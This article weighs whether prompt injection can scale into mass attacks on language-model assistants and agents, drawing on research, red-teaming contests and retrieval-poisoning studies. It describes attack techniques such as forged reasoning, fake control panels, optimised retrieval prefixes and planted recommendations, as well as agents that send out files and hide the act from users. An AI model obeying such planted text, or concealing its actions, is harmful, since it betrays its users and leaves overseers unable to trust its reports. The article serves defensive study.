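# Whether prompt injection can scale into practical attacks on language models

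## What is prompt injection, and what would it take for it to scale?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model, the kind of program that runs ChatGPT and similar assistants. The attacker places text in the model's input so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer. This text, usually called a payload, can be in a web page, an email, a file or anything else the software passes to the model. The attack works without a password or a conventional programming error, as long as the model reads the payload and acts on it.

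Prompt injection is known to work on a single assistant some of the time. It is less clear whether it can be used to attack many people and many products at once. That depends on how these systems take in text.

### What the model reads

A language model takes a sequence of text and computes which token, a word or fragment of a word, is likely to come next. It adds one token, reads the lengthened sequence, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Developers first train the model on a huge amount of writing, then train it again to do what people ask. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) points out that without the second stage, a model given a simple sum may reply with another sum, because that is a plausible continuation.

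Everything the model can take into account at a given moment is in its context window, a sequence of tokens with a maximum length. In most products the window begins with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the developer that users normally don't see. The conversation follows. Many products also use retrieval, in which software searches the web, a mailbox or a company's files for passages relevant to the question and copies them into the window. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, for example by sending email, running code or making payments. The model writes a request for an action, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the window as more text.

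Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise a bakery's web page. The software fetches the page and puts its text after the request. At the bottom of the page, below the opening hours and price list, the baker has written in white letters on a white background that any AI reader should finish its summary with a short poem about bread. Human visitors don't see this sentence, but the model receives it with the rest of the text. The user may well get a summary that ends in a poem, which the baker wanted but neither the user nor the developer did.

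Attackers can use the same route to do more harm. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives two examples. In one, an assistant helping a user find an apartment recommends the wrong one because the listing contains planted text. In the other, an agent given broad instructions to handle overnight email finds the user's bank statements and sends them to a stranger. The model plays much the same role in all these cases. They differ in the wording of the payload and in what the surrounding software lets the model do.

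### Who attacks whom

In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter in which GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, was told to translate a passage that contained a contrary instruction. GPT-3 followed the instruction in the passage, even when the original prompt warned that the text might contain tricks and told the model to ignore them. The next day, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) called this a security hole and proposed the term "prompt injection". He thought it arose because developers combined their own instructions and a stranger's text into one string before sending it to the model. Three days later, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that replied to any mention of remote work, and people made it post nonsense and threats.

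In those early cases the user was the attacker and typed the payload into the product, which is called direct prompt injection. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, instead planted instructions in material that a model would read during its work, such as a web page or an email. They called this indirect prompt injection. Here the user is the victim, and the attacker needs no access to the product. When they tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, it ended the session if a user typed certain forbidden prompts, but the same prompts worked when they came in through a web page. TechTarget describes a similar vulnerability in Microsoft's office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. In that case, known as EchoLeak, an outsider only had to send an email, because retrieval then brought it into the assistant's context.

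Jailbreaking is something else, although people mix the two up constantly. Willison (2024) complained about exactly this. By his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, jailbreaking tries to get past the safety rules trained into the model itself, whereas prompt injection attacks an application that joins trusted and untrusted text. With no joining there is no prompt injection. Not everyone keeps to this. Ye and colleagues, for instance, count a jailbreak as prompt injection when the user's text imitates a more privileged source, such as the system prompt. For the question of scale the important difference is in who has to cooperate. A jailbreak normally needs a user who wants the forbidden answer; an indirect injection needs only a user who asks for a summary. (Data poisoning, which tampers with what a model learns before anyone uses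 it, is a different attack again.)

### Why a model follows a stranger's text

Prompt injection is possible partly because the model receives the developer's text, the user's input and any retrieved content as a single sequence of tokens, with no separate channel for the trusted text.

Training supplies the second, a general tendency to act on text that looks like instructions. Developers reward a model for following instructions however they are worded and wherever they appear in a text, because an assistant that needed them in a fixed format would be much less useful. The same tendency applies to a payload, since it is also an instruction.

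Developers of modern models put special markers around each stretch of text to show its source. The markers assign the text a role: system, user, assistant, the model's own reasoning, or tool output. Web pages and retrieved emails normally arrive in the tool role, and developers train models to rank instructions by source, with tool output at the bottom. But nothing enforces the ranking. An operating system refuses to open a protected file for a program without permission, however the program phrases the request, whereas a role marker is just more input to a language model, and its effect on the output depends on training.

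Ye and colleagues tried to measure the effect of role markers inside the model. They took ordinary web text, wrapped identical passages in each of the five role markers, and trained a simple classifier, which they call a role probe, to tell from the model's internal activations which marker surrounded a passage. Because the wording was the same in every role, the probe could learn only the trace that a marker leaves. They then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening. With correct markers, it gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with every marker removed and 85% with the whole conversation marked as the user's words. Apparently, text that sounds like a model's reasoning leaves the same trace as text that carries the reasoning marker, even when it is marked as something else.

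In the test closest to indirect injection, Ye and colleagues put user-style text under the tool marker, using 200 real conversations and four open models. The probes still assigned the user role a probability of 76 to 88%, and never assigned the tool role more than 20%.

The researchers also ran attacks to test whether these activations bear on behaviour. An agent had to summarise a web page containing a planted command to send a secret file to an outside server. They kept the command fixed and varied the framing around it across 212 templates, some of which simply claimed that the user had written what followed. Over 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose almost steadily with how strongly the command registered as user text, from 2% in the lowest band to 70% in the highest. Because the researchers controlled the framing, this is better evidence than a bare correlation. Some framings may still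 raise compliance in a way that the probe misses, though the relation held after controlling for the role that each template claimed. The probes cover four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the paper leaves larger ones to future work.

Models often resist injections even though role markers do so little. Ye and colleagues propose two ways a model can do this. It can identify the text as coming from a web page, and so as having no authority, or it can recognize the text as resembling attacks from its training. To distinguish between the two, they followed the planted command on the web page with forged reasoning, written in the target model's style, which argued that it was fine to comply. In 100 attacks per setting, the command alone worked 0 to 2% of the time on all but one model, where it worked 26% of the time. Adding the forged reasoning raised the success rate to between 56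 and 70% on every model. A low success rate for familiar attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist unfamiliar ones.

Language models can be called suggestible if they tend to act on instructions or claims in their input without regard to who wrote them. This general weakness varies between models, and for the same model it depends on how the input is phrased.

### Two comparisons, with databases and with people

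Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old attack on databases. Programs send commands to a database in SQL, a formal language. If a program builds its command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL that makes the database delete a table. Parameterised queries prevent this completely. The program sends the command with blanks in it and the visitor's text separately, and the database engine never interprets that text as part of the command.

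In 2022 Willison hoped prompt injection could be fixed the same way, with an interface that had one slot for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that one variant of GPT-3 already had both slots and still followed instructions in the data slot. Within days Willison wrote, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. By April 2023 he had added a note to his first post saying the two-slot fix would be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, on the current architecture.

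Advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, has since reflected that doubt. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, its technical director for platforms research, argues that the comparison does harm because engineers who know SQL injection expect a similar fix. A database engine treats commands and data as different things, and parameterised queries keep them separate where a carelessly written program would mix them. In a language model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Filters for suspicious text, training to prefer trusted instructions, and labels around untrusted passages all try to add a distinction that the model does not inherently make.

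He also compares a language model to a confused deputy, the established term for a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into using its privileges. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable". He therefore advises its owners to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, and perhaps not to use a language model for the job if they cannot accept the remaining risk. He is also worried by the history of SQL injection, which was known in the 1990s but peaked around 2010, when a great many websites used databases and their builders had never dealt with the problem.

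A language model receives trusted and untrusted text as a single sequence of tokens, but that doesn't prove it can't keep them apart. People hear their manager and a stranger through the same ears and mostly don't confuse the two, and a model might in principle learn to do the same. Ye and colleagues treat the failure as one that better design or training could fix, if the boundary between roles survived into the model's internal representations. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), say that nobody knows whether a model with a single channel for trusted and untrusted text can be immune. The NCSC's argument does establish that there is no guarantee like the one a parameterised query gives for every possible input. What a model learns holds for inputs that resemble its training, and an attacker can look for others.

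OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which manipulates people into giving away access or money. One payload from 2025 was written as a friendly follow-up note from a colleague and claimed that the assistant had full authorisation to process employee data. In testing, it worked half the time when the user made one particular request. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some callers will lie successfully, so the company caps the refunds.

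The comparison with scams is a good guide to design, but it doesn't accurately describe how the deception works. Schneier and Raghavan imagine a customer at a drive-through restaurant who orders a burger and then asks for the contents of the till. Staff refuse because they know what their job is, who is asking and what is normal, and because people tend to stop and reconsider when something feels off, which models don't do. The forged-reasoning experiments give this some support. When Ye and colleagues replaced the plausible excuses in their forgeries with absurd ones, such as the colour of the user's shirt, the success rate on requests that the models should have refused fell only from 63% to 60%, whereas a con artist needs a plausible story. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* also objects that the flaw is technical, and that talk of scams shifts responsibility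 from the company to its users. That is fair as far as users are concerned, but some protections, such as a cap on refunds, are the company's job.

The most important difference for scale between deceiving people and deceiving an assistant is that the assistant runs the same model for all its users. An attacker can rehearse on a private account and then use what worked, whereas a swindler who fools one cashier has to start again with the next. Running one service also helps the provider defend it. Willison (2025) notes in *Prompt injection* that a central service can watch its whole user base for new attack patterns, which should leave a successful attack only a short time to work.

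### Five meanings of scale

An attack can be large in several mostly unrelated ways. Greshake and colleagues sketched or demonstrated most of them in 2023.

- One payload reaches many users. Their examples include a public page that a search assistant retrieves for anyone who asks the right question.
- The payload works on many models, including models that the attacker never tested.
- It spreads without further effort by the attacker. In a mock email client, a model read a malicious message, looked up the user's contacts and forwarded the message to them, where other models might read it.
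- It persists. A model in a mock chat application saved part of the payload to its long-term memory, and after a reset the payload took effect again as soon as the user asked about the previous conversation.
- Each victim costs the attacker little. Greshake and colleagues argued that prompt injection takes less skill and money than earlier attacks on machine learning, and almost no knowledge of the model.

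These demonstrations showed that the attacks were possible but did not report success rates. The mock applications served prepared content and had no access to real systems. The team also tried a messier setting, planting payloads in code that GitHub's Copilot would read while completing a programmer's work. The effect shrank considerably when that code was part of a larger application.

An attack can scale in one of these five ways without scaling in the others. An injection in a page that a million people summarise with the same assistant reaches many users but only one model. A payload that works on every model on the market reaches only one user if it is emailed to a single executive. A worm may spread fast but disappear the same afternoon, when the provider changes a filter.

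### Counting completed attacks

A simple piece of accounting keeps these things in order:

$$E = N \times f \times c$$

*E* is the expected number of completed attacks. *N* is the number of encounters, or times a model reads the payload. *f* is the chance that the model follows it. *c* is the chance that, once the model follows it, the agent has the access it needs and completes the harmful act. If models read the payload a million times and follow it 1% of the time, and a tenth of those cases end in harm, the attacker can expect 1,000 completed attacks, with fewer victims if some people are attacked more than once.

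Reach, spread and persistence all affect *N*. The range of models an attack works on affects *f*, which depends on the model that actually answers. This may not be the advertised model if the provider substitutes another. Cost is separate from the product, and dividing the attacker's spending by *E* gives the cost per completed attack.

Published figures seldom measure the same factor. Most report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted, which depends on what counts as an attempt. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) collected instructions that people had planted in real web pages, then ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised such pages. Compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models reading plain text, and fell to between 0.2 and 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure.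 These rates estimate *f* for payloads that mostly just order the model to drop its task. They don't measure *c*, because a model that is only summarising a page can't do things like transfer money. The 2 to 70% reported by Ye and colleagues mixes the two factors. An attempt counted as a success only if the file left the machine, but the experimenters had given the agent the file and the means to send it, and on a real computer either might be missing.

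The last factor involves several steps. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) treats injection as the first of seven stages, and the later ones include gaining privileges, persisting, moving to other systems and finally doing the damage. The attack can stop at any of these stages, so a model that fully accepts the injected instructions may still not do what the attacker wants. For example, OpenAI describes a check in ChatGPT that looks for information from the conversation being sent to a third party, then either blocks the transfer or asks the user.

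Multiplying *f* from one study by *c* from another can give a badly wrong estimate, because the models that follow payloads most readily may be the ones with the least access. In an invented case with a million encounters, a summariser with no tools reads the payload 900,000 times and follows it 8% of the time. In the other 100,000 encounters, a well-defended agent follows it 0.5% of the time, and half of those cases end in harm. The expected number of completed attacks is 250. But the average chance of following is 7.25%, the average chance of completion over all encounters is 5%, and applying the product of those averages to a million encounters gives 3,625. The formula is correct, but *c* should be averaged only over the cases in which the model followed the payload, not over every system.

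*E* also doesn't measure the risk that an attack hits many people at once. Outcomes for users of the same assistant are correlated, since a payload that gets past the model once will probably do so again and a single patch can stop it for everyone. One attack might therefore compromise a few people every day, while another with the same expected number of victims compromises nobody for months and then a great many in an afternoon. Evidence for *N* has to come from what deployed systems read, evidence for *f* from tests of the models that read it, and evidence for *c* from the permissions those same systems hold.

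## Does the same planted text work on different models?

Someone who plants a payload on a public web page can't choose which model will read it. One visitor's assistant may run on an OpenAI model and another's on a Google model, and either company may replace its model next month. How many people the payload can affect therefore depends partly on transfer, which is how well a payload written for one model works on another.

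Researchers were interested in transfer between models before agents were common. In 2023 Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and colleagues published what they called universal and transferable attacks. These were strings of mostly meaningless text, found by an optimisation program, that a user could add to the end of many different forbidden requests. The strings were jailbreaks, but the same method can be used to word an injection. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested it alongside 20 other wordings in *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks* and found it only moderately effective. The best evidence on transfer now comes from contests in which people write the payloads by hand.

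### The 2026 competition

Gray Swan AI, a company that tests the security of AI systems, runs public contests in which people attack AI agents for prize money. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest that the company ran with several AI developers and the British and American government institutes for AI security. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios.

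Each scenario started in the middle of a conversation. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. The participant controls the text of a marketing message in the inbox and has to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Eighteen scenarios used agents with tools like these email tools, 15 used agents that write code, and eight used agents that operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard.

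In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent also hid what it had done. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's reply revealed the attack. Each attempt tested one payload on one model in one scenario. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the 37 scenarios that remain after excluding four pilots, participants succeeded at least once against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 and against Opus 4.5 in 13.

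These rates are lower than the rates of harmful action because they count only attacks that the model's reply also concealed from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply concealed this in roughly half of those cases. If the harm is a stolen file, the 16% is more relevant, since the file is gone whether or not the user finds out.

Other features of the contest made success easier than it would be in real life. Participants could read the whole conversation before they wrote anything, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Someone writing to a stranger's assistant would normally know neither. Gray Swan also asked vendors to switch off any filters around their models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks and warn against reading them as frequencies in real use.

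The researchers disabled "thinking", in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, in ten of the contest's 13 models to be fair to models that don't have it. It is harder to say how this affected the results. When the researchers later tested one model, Kimi K2, both ways, payloads worked 30% of the time with thinking and 35% without. But Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026), the developer's report on its tests of that model, gives mixed results for the older Claude Opus 4.8. Thinking cut the success rate from 17.4% to 7.0% of attempts in coding tasks but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in a web browser.

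### Rerunning the payloads on every model

To measure transfer, Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful payloads for each pairing of model and scenario, 2,679 in total. They ran each payload once on each of the 13 models and on two more, skipping the screen-based scenarios for models that can't read images. The success rate depended heavily on which model the payload had first worked on.

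| Model originally beaten | Payloads | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% (same model again) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | above 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | above 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

Payloads that beat the most robust model therefore worked about half the time or more on nearly every other model, but those that beat a weak model mostly failed on the strongest ones. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes the same pattern. CAISI, the American institute, helped design the analysis, so its account isn't an independent check.

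Across all payloads, the success rate was 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B and 2.5% on Opus 4.5. The 2.5% is too high as an estimate of transfer, because the set includes the 44 payloads that had already succeeded against Opus 4.5. If those 44 worked at least half the time, they produced at least 22 of the about 67 successes on Opus 4.5, which leaves a success rate of under 2% for payloads written for other models.

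Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the payloads that beat a robust model exploit something basic in how all models follow instructions, while weaker models also fall for simpler tricks. They may be right, but the table would show much the same one-way pattern if every model had the same kind of weakness. Suppose that payloads differ only in strength and models only in resistance, and that a payload works when its strength exceeds the model's resistance. Any payload strong enough to beat Opus 4.5 would then beat the weaker models too, and most payloads that beat a weak model would fail on Opus 4.5.

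The 44–81% range also comes from only 44 payloads in at most 17 scenarios. If those scenarios were easy ones, some of the apparent transfer is due to the scenario rather than the payload. The payloads may also contain far fewer than 44 separate ideas. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of contest activity, and participants were free to adapt an attack that worked on one model for the others. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the transfer results.

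Success rates for separate models also don't show how many payloads work on more than one model. If 50% of a set of payloads work on each of two models, the same half may work on both, or a different half on each. This matters for mass attacks because an attacker with a single web page needs a payload that works on both.

Payloads that had succeeded against a model didn't always succeed when rerun on the same model. A model normally picks each token partly at random from the likely ones, so the same input can lead to different actions. On the Claude and GPT models, and on several weaker ones, the rerun succeeded at least half the time. The rerun success rate is the right baseline for the transfer rates, because a payload that works 60% of the time on its original model and 50% of the time on another is only slightly less effective on the second.

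### Near-universal payloads

Some participants reused one text almost unchanged. Dziemian and colleagues used software to score the successful payloads for similarity, linked the pairs above a threshold, and found five groups that covered at least three scenarios each. The largest group has 63 near-identical payloads, all by one person, which together succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The text presents the conversation as a simulation and includes a fake control panel, whose contents the models apparently treated as privileged instructions.

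This coverage is impressive, but 63 successes can cover at most a third of the 189 combinations of nine models and 21 scenarios. The group also contains only successes, so it doesn't show how often the same text failed. The success rate of the wider strategy, presenting the task as a simulation, game or fiction, gives a rough idea. It worked in 3.7% of the attempts that used it, compared with an average of 3.2% across the whole contest.

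No strategy stood out by much. The researchers sorted the attempts into 27 strategies, most of which succeeded between 3% and 4.3% of the time. The most successful was forged reasoning, which Ye and colleagues also used in their experiments on role markers. Attempts usually combined about four strategies, so the effect of each one is hard to separate, but the choice of model seems to have mattered more than the choice of strategy.

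The texts in such a family are near-identical, but the attacker still changes a sentence or a few words to suit each scenario, for example to name the tool that the agent should use. That is a small job for someone attacking a known product, but an attacker who plants text on a public web page can't rewrite it for each agent that reads it. A template that needs even one correct detail about the agent will fail on agents where that detail is wrong.

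### Are more capable models harder to fool?

More capable models may be slightly harder to attack, but the evidence is weak. If greater capability did make models more robust, attacks would become harder to transfer each year even if nobody worked on the problem. Dziemian and colleagues compared the attack success rate against each model with its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult graduate-level science questions. The correlation was −0.31, so models with higher scores tended to be slightly harder to attack. But the p-value was 0.3, so a correlation at least this strong would appear about 30% of the time even if there were no relationship.

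That is weak evidence for or against a link. With only 13 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 in size to be statistically significant, so a moderate relationship could easily be missed. The individual cases are more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, yet attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, the more capable models did resist better, with attack success rates of 0.5% for Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and the way its developer trained it matter more than capability.

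Even within a model family, the ranking of models by robustness can change from one test to another. In the browser tests in Anthropic's system card, with thinking on and no extra safeguards, attackers succeeded in 29.7% of attempts on Claude Mythos 5 and 0.93% on the less capable Claude Sonnet 5. On a newer set of Gray Swan payloads, Mythos 5 was more robust than Sonnet 5. A model's resistance therefore depends on the attack, and an attacker can't use a single ranking to predict which payloads will work on which models.

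### The contests before and after

Gray Swan ran an earlier, larger contest in March and April 2025, which Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. Gray Swan reports that the success rate ranged from 1.47% to 6.49% depending on the model.

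These rates can't be compared with those of 2026 to measure progress, because participants in 2025 could also attack by typing to the agent directly and could spread an attack over several messages. Their goal was to make the agent break its rules, and they generally didn't have to hide the breach.

The transfer results are easier to compare, and they agree. Payloads that worked on robust models in 2025 also tended to work on weaker ones. Models from the same developer, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, tended to be vulnerable to the same payloads, and the researchers warned of "correlated failures across different AI systems". In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on the results, Zou put the share of attacks that transfer between models at 15–50%. The payloads also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which were not in the contest, so participants can't have tuned the payloads to them.

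The 2025 paper also measures a near-universal payload better than the 2026 paper does. The researchers describe a template with a blank for the harmful request. It worked in 58%, 50% and 45% of the tested scenarios on three Gemini models, and in 33% on both Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B. These models are all old now. The researchers add that most successful attacks were closely tailored to one scenario and one model.

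The results from 2025 and 2026 agree, but this is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated groups would be. The same company ran both contests on the same platform, and the two papers share some authors.

In a later round in early 2026, Gray Swan and its partners collected attacks in 28 new scenarios and selected 1,130 that transferred well between models. Anthropic ran them on its own and competitors' models, all with thinking enabled. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time on Claude Opus 5, 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.1% on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. For comparison, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single "very strong" attack from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time on Opus 4.5.

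Judging by these numbers, payloads chosen because they transfer now seem to fail almost every time on the most robust models, at least on the first try. But Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and developers receive the contest attacks on their own models and can train on them. The tests of competitors' models may have included filters that the Claude models ran without, which would understate Anthropic's lead. The new models also faced payloads written earlier, and a person attacking Opus 5 directly might do better.

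By Anthropic's own figures, even a well-chosen payload will fail on the great majority of agents that run a recent model, unless it is one of the few that work reliably. Anthropic also writes in the same system card that a single payload on a public page "can compromise any agent that processes it", which is fair only as a warning that no agent is immune.

### From attempts to users

An attack success rate of 0.5% in the contest means that one attempt in 200 succeeded, not that one user in 200 would fall victim. Many attempts were drafts that participants tried once and threw away, which no attacker would plant on a web page. The rate also depends on which payloads people tried. For Opus 4.5, it was 0.5% in the contest, 2.5% in the reruns and 4.7% on the set of strong attacks.

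How success is distributed across payloads matters to an attacker. Suppose a model has 10,000 users who will all have it read whatever the attacker plants, and the attacker has 1,000 payloads to choose from. Here are two possible distributions.

- Every payload works on any given user with a probability of 1%.
- Twenty of the payloads work on any given user with a probability of 50%, and the other 980 never work.

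In both cases, a test that tries all the payloads equally often will find a success rate of 1%, and an attacker who picks a payload at random can expect 100 victims on average. But in the first case the attacker will get close to 100 victims whichever payload they pick, whereas in the second they will get none 98% of the time and about 5,000 the rest of the time.

If the attacker first tests payloads on a private account, it takes 100 attempts on average in both cases to see one succeed. In the first case that success was luck, and planting the payload will still produce about 100 victims. In the second case the attacker has found one of the good payloads and can expect 5,000 victims.

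The way to tell these cases apart is to run the successful payloads again. If *p* is the probability that a given payload works, and E stands for the average over all the payloads tried, then

$$\text{rerun success rate} = \frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]}$$

This comes to 1% in the first case and 50% in the second. In Dziemian and colleagues' data on Opus 4.5, participants succeeded in 0.5% of attempts. If all payloads had been equally good, the successful ones would have worked again about 0.5% of the time, but they worked again at least 50% of the time. The researchers reran only a sample of the successes, so the formula doesn't apply exactly, but a hundredfold difference leaves little doubt that the real distribution is much more like the second case.

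So even when the average success rate is low, a particular payload can work on most of a model's users or on almost none of them. An attacker who doesn't test will usually have one that works on almost none.

However, the reruns repeated the same conversation with the same tools and target action. Real users of one model ask for different things, through products with different instructions, so an attack's results should be less correlated across users. The situation also seems to matter in Anthropic's tests. If every attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.1% chance of success, an attacker would succeed within 15 attempts about 38% of the time. Anthropic reports 20%, so successes seem to be concentrated in some scenarios.

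Cui and colleagues tested the effect of the product more directly. They combined 37 applications with 185 injected tasks and 21 ways of wording the attack, for a total of 143,745 queries. Thirty of the applications used real system prompts from OpenAI's GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that people build and share, and the other seven were simple research tasks. On the small open model Llama 3 8B, the injections succeeded 32% of the time on average in the real applications, compared with 12% in the research tasks. In the most vulnerable real application, they succeeded 66% of the time. The absolute rates are weak evidence about current products, because the models were old and fairly weak and, to count as a success, a model only had to answer the injected request without refusing.

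The differences are still informative, because the model and the set of injections were the same throughout. Cui and colleagues think that applications with a broad purpose are more vulnerable because an injected task can look like another request from the user, while a narrow application tends to stick to its task. If so, a payload that works on one person's general-purpose assistant has a good chance of working on other people's, since they run the same model with the same broad instructions, but it is less likely to work on a specialised product built on that model.

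## How can one planted text reach many users?

A payload that would work on most assistants still has no effect until one of them reads it. Which assistants read it depends on where the attacker plants it.

| Where the text is | What has to happen before a model reads it | Whom one placement can reach | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web page | A user asks a question and the search system selects the page | Everyone whose question brings up the page | The site's owner or moderators |
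| Email or shared document | An assistant retrieves it while answering the recipient's question | The recipients | The recipients or their employer |
| Link that pre-fills a prompt | A user clicks it | Everyone who clicks | Whoever runs the page with the link |
| Code repository | A developer starts an agent in a copy of the project | Everyone who works on a copy | The maintainers, but not from existing copies |
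| Add-on registry | A user installs the add-on | Everyone who installs it | The registry, but not from users' computers |
| Review on a shop's website | The shop's chatbot collects it and a visitor asks about the product | That shop's visitors | The shop |

### The retrieval bottleneck

A search assistant reads only the few passages that its search system selects for the user's question. Many systems use an embedding model, which converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts about similar things. The system then selects the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. A passage that contains only a command to an AI is unrelated to the user's question, so the system is unlikely to select it.

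In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted text would be retrieved from 11 standard collections, each containing 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. For each of 100 questions per collection, they added one planted text and checked whether it appeared in the top five results. An ordinary payload never did. Many earlier demonstrations had skipped the retrieval step, for example by having the user ask about the latest email when the attacker had sent it.

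To get into the top five, the planted text has to beat the fifth-best genuine document:

$$\text{sim}(q,\; x + D) > s_5(q)$$

Here *q* is the question, *D* is the payload, *x* is a short prefix that the attacker adds to it, sim is the similarity of the two embeddings, and *s*₅ is the score of the fifth-best genuine document. Chang and colleagues used a program to search for a prefix that raises the left-hand side. The program tries random strings, keeps those that score best and builds the next batch from them. It needs only ordinary paid access to the embedding model. With a prefix of about ten tokens, the payload reached the top five almost every time on most collections. Finding a prefix cost as little as $0.21 per question.

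The size of the collection had no visible effect on the attack's success, but the quality of the competing passages did. On a large collection of web passages, *s*₅ averaged 0.75 when the attack succeeded and was as high as 0.82 when it failed. The attack is therefore harder when many good pages already answer the question, which is probably often true of popular questions.

These results apply better to a company's document store or a mailbox than to the open web. Chang and colleagues tested only embedding search, without the keyword matching and second round of ranking that many search systems add. They built each prefix for one known question. Rewording that question lowered the attack's success rate by less than ten points on most collections, but a prefix built for a question about travel expenses won't work for one about parental leave. The attacker also has to guess the embedding model.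 Prefixes built on a small Qwen model worked only 10% of the time against OpenAI's, although those built on OpenAI's model worked 74% of the time on average across the models tested.

### Pages that search already returns

It is easier to add text to a page that already ranks well. *Decision Models as Retrieval Gates Against Injection and Pollution* (2026) reports a test on an artificial collection of pages, where the payload sat inside the most relevant page for each of 1,000 questions. The search still returned that page for 986 of the questions.

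Anyone can add text to pages on sites like Reddit and Wikipedia. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied agents that split a question into many web searches and write a report with citations. An attacker can't predict the searches, but different questions on the same topic often led the agents to some of the same pages. The researchers gave three open-source systems 176 questions on 11 topics, and 17–23% of the pages retrieved came from sites where users write the content. On at least ten of the topics, each system retrieved at least one of these user-written pages for more than one question. One system retrieved the same YouTube page for all 11 questions in a product comparison.

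The researchers then simulated an attack by intercepting the search results, without changing the live web. For each topic and system, they picked the most frequently retrieved user-written page and added to its search snippet about 13 words recommending a business or product that doesn't exist. The agents received the edited snippet in 57–76% of runs, and the invented name appeared in 22–37% of all reports. The higher range in the paper's abstract, 38–51%, covers only runs in which the agent received the edited snippet.

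A real attacker can't choose which words of a page the search engine shows in its snippet, so Zhang and colleagues also added a longer passage to the end of whole Reddit threads, three per topic. The invented name appeared in 18–31% of reports. The planted text was a recommendation, which the agents could repeat without disobeying anyone, and they might have been warier of a command in the same place. The agents also ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and by now old model.

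How often agents received the planted text varied a lot by topic. Pages about cancelling a cable subscription came up repeatedly, but no agent received the planted text in the small set of questions on weight-loss supplements. In a broader test with 460 questions about supplements and similar substances, an agent received it in 21.5% of runs and recommended a nonexistent compound in 10%.

Zhang and colleagues couldn't attack the commercial systems without publishing false information, so they measured how often the systems cited user-written pages. Such pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research, but only 0.4% (three of 748) of those from OpenAI's system. An attacker therefore seems much less likely to reach OpenAI's users through these pages, though a system can read pages that it doesn't cite.

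Removing the text is up to whoever moderates the page. After an early version of the study came out, moderators of Reddit communities about supplements said people were already trying this, and changed their practices. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how long such posts survive, but they mention an editor on Chinese Wikipedia whose hundreds of invented articles on Russian history stayed up for over a decade. Khodayari and colleagues have collected real injections from the public web, but finding one on a page doesn't show that any assistant retrieved it.

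### Email and shared documents

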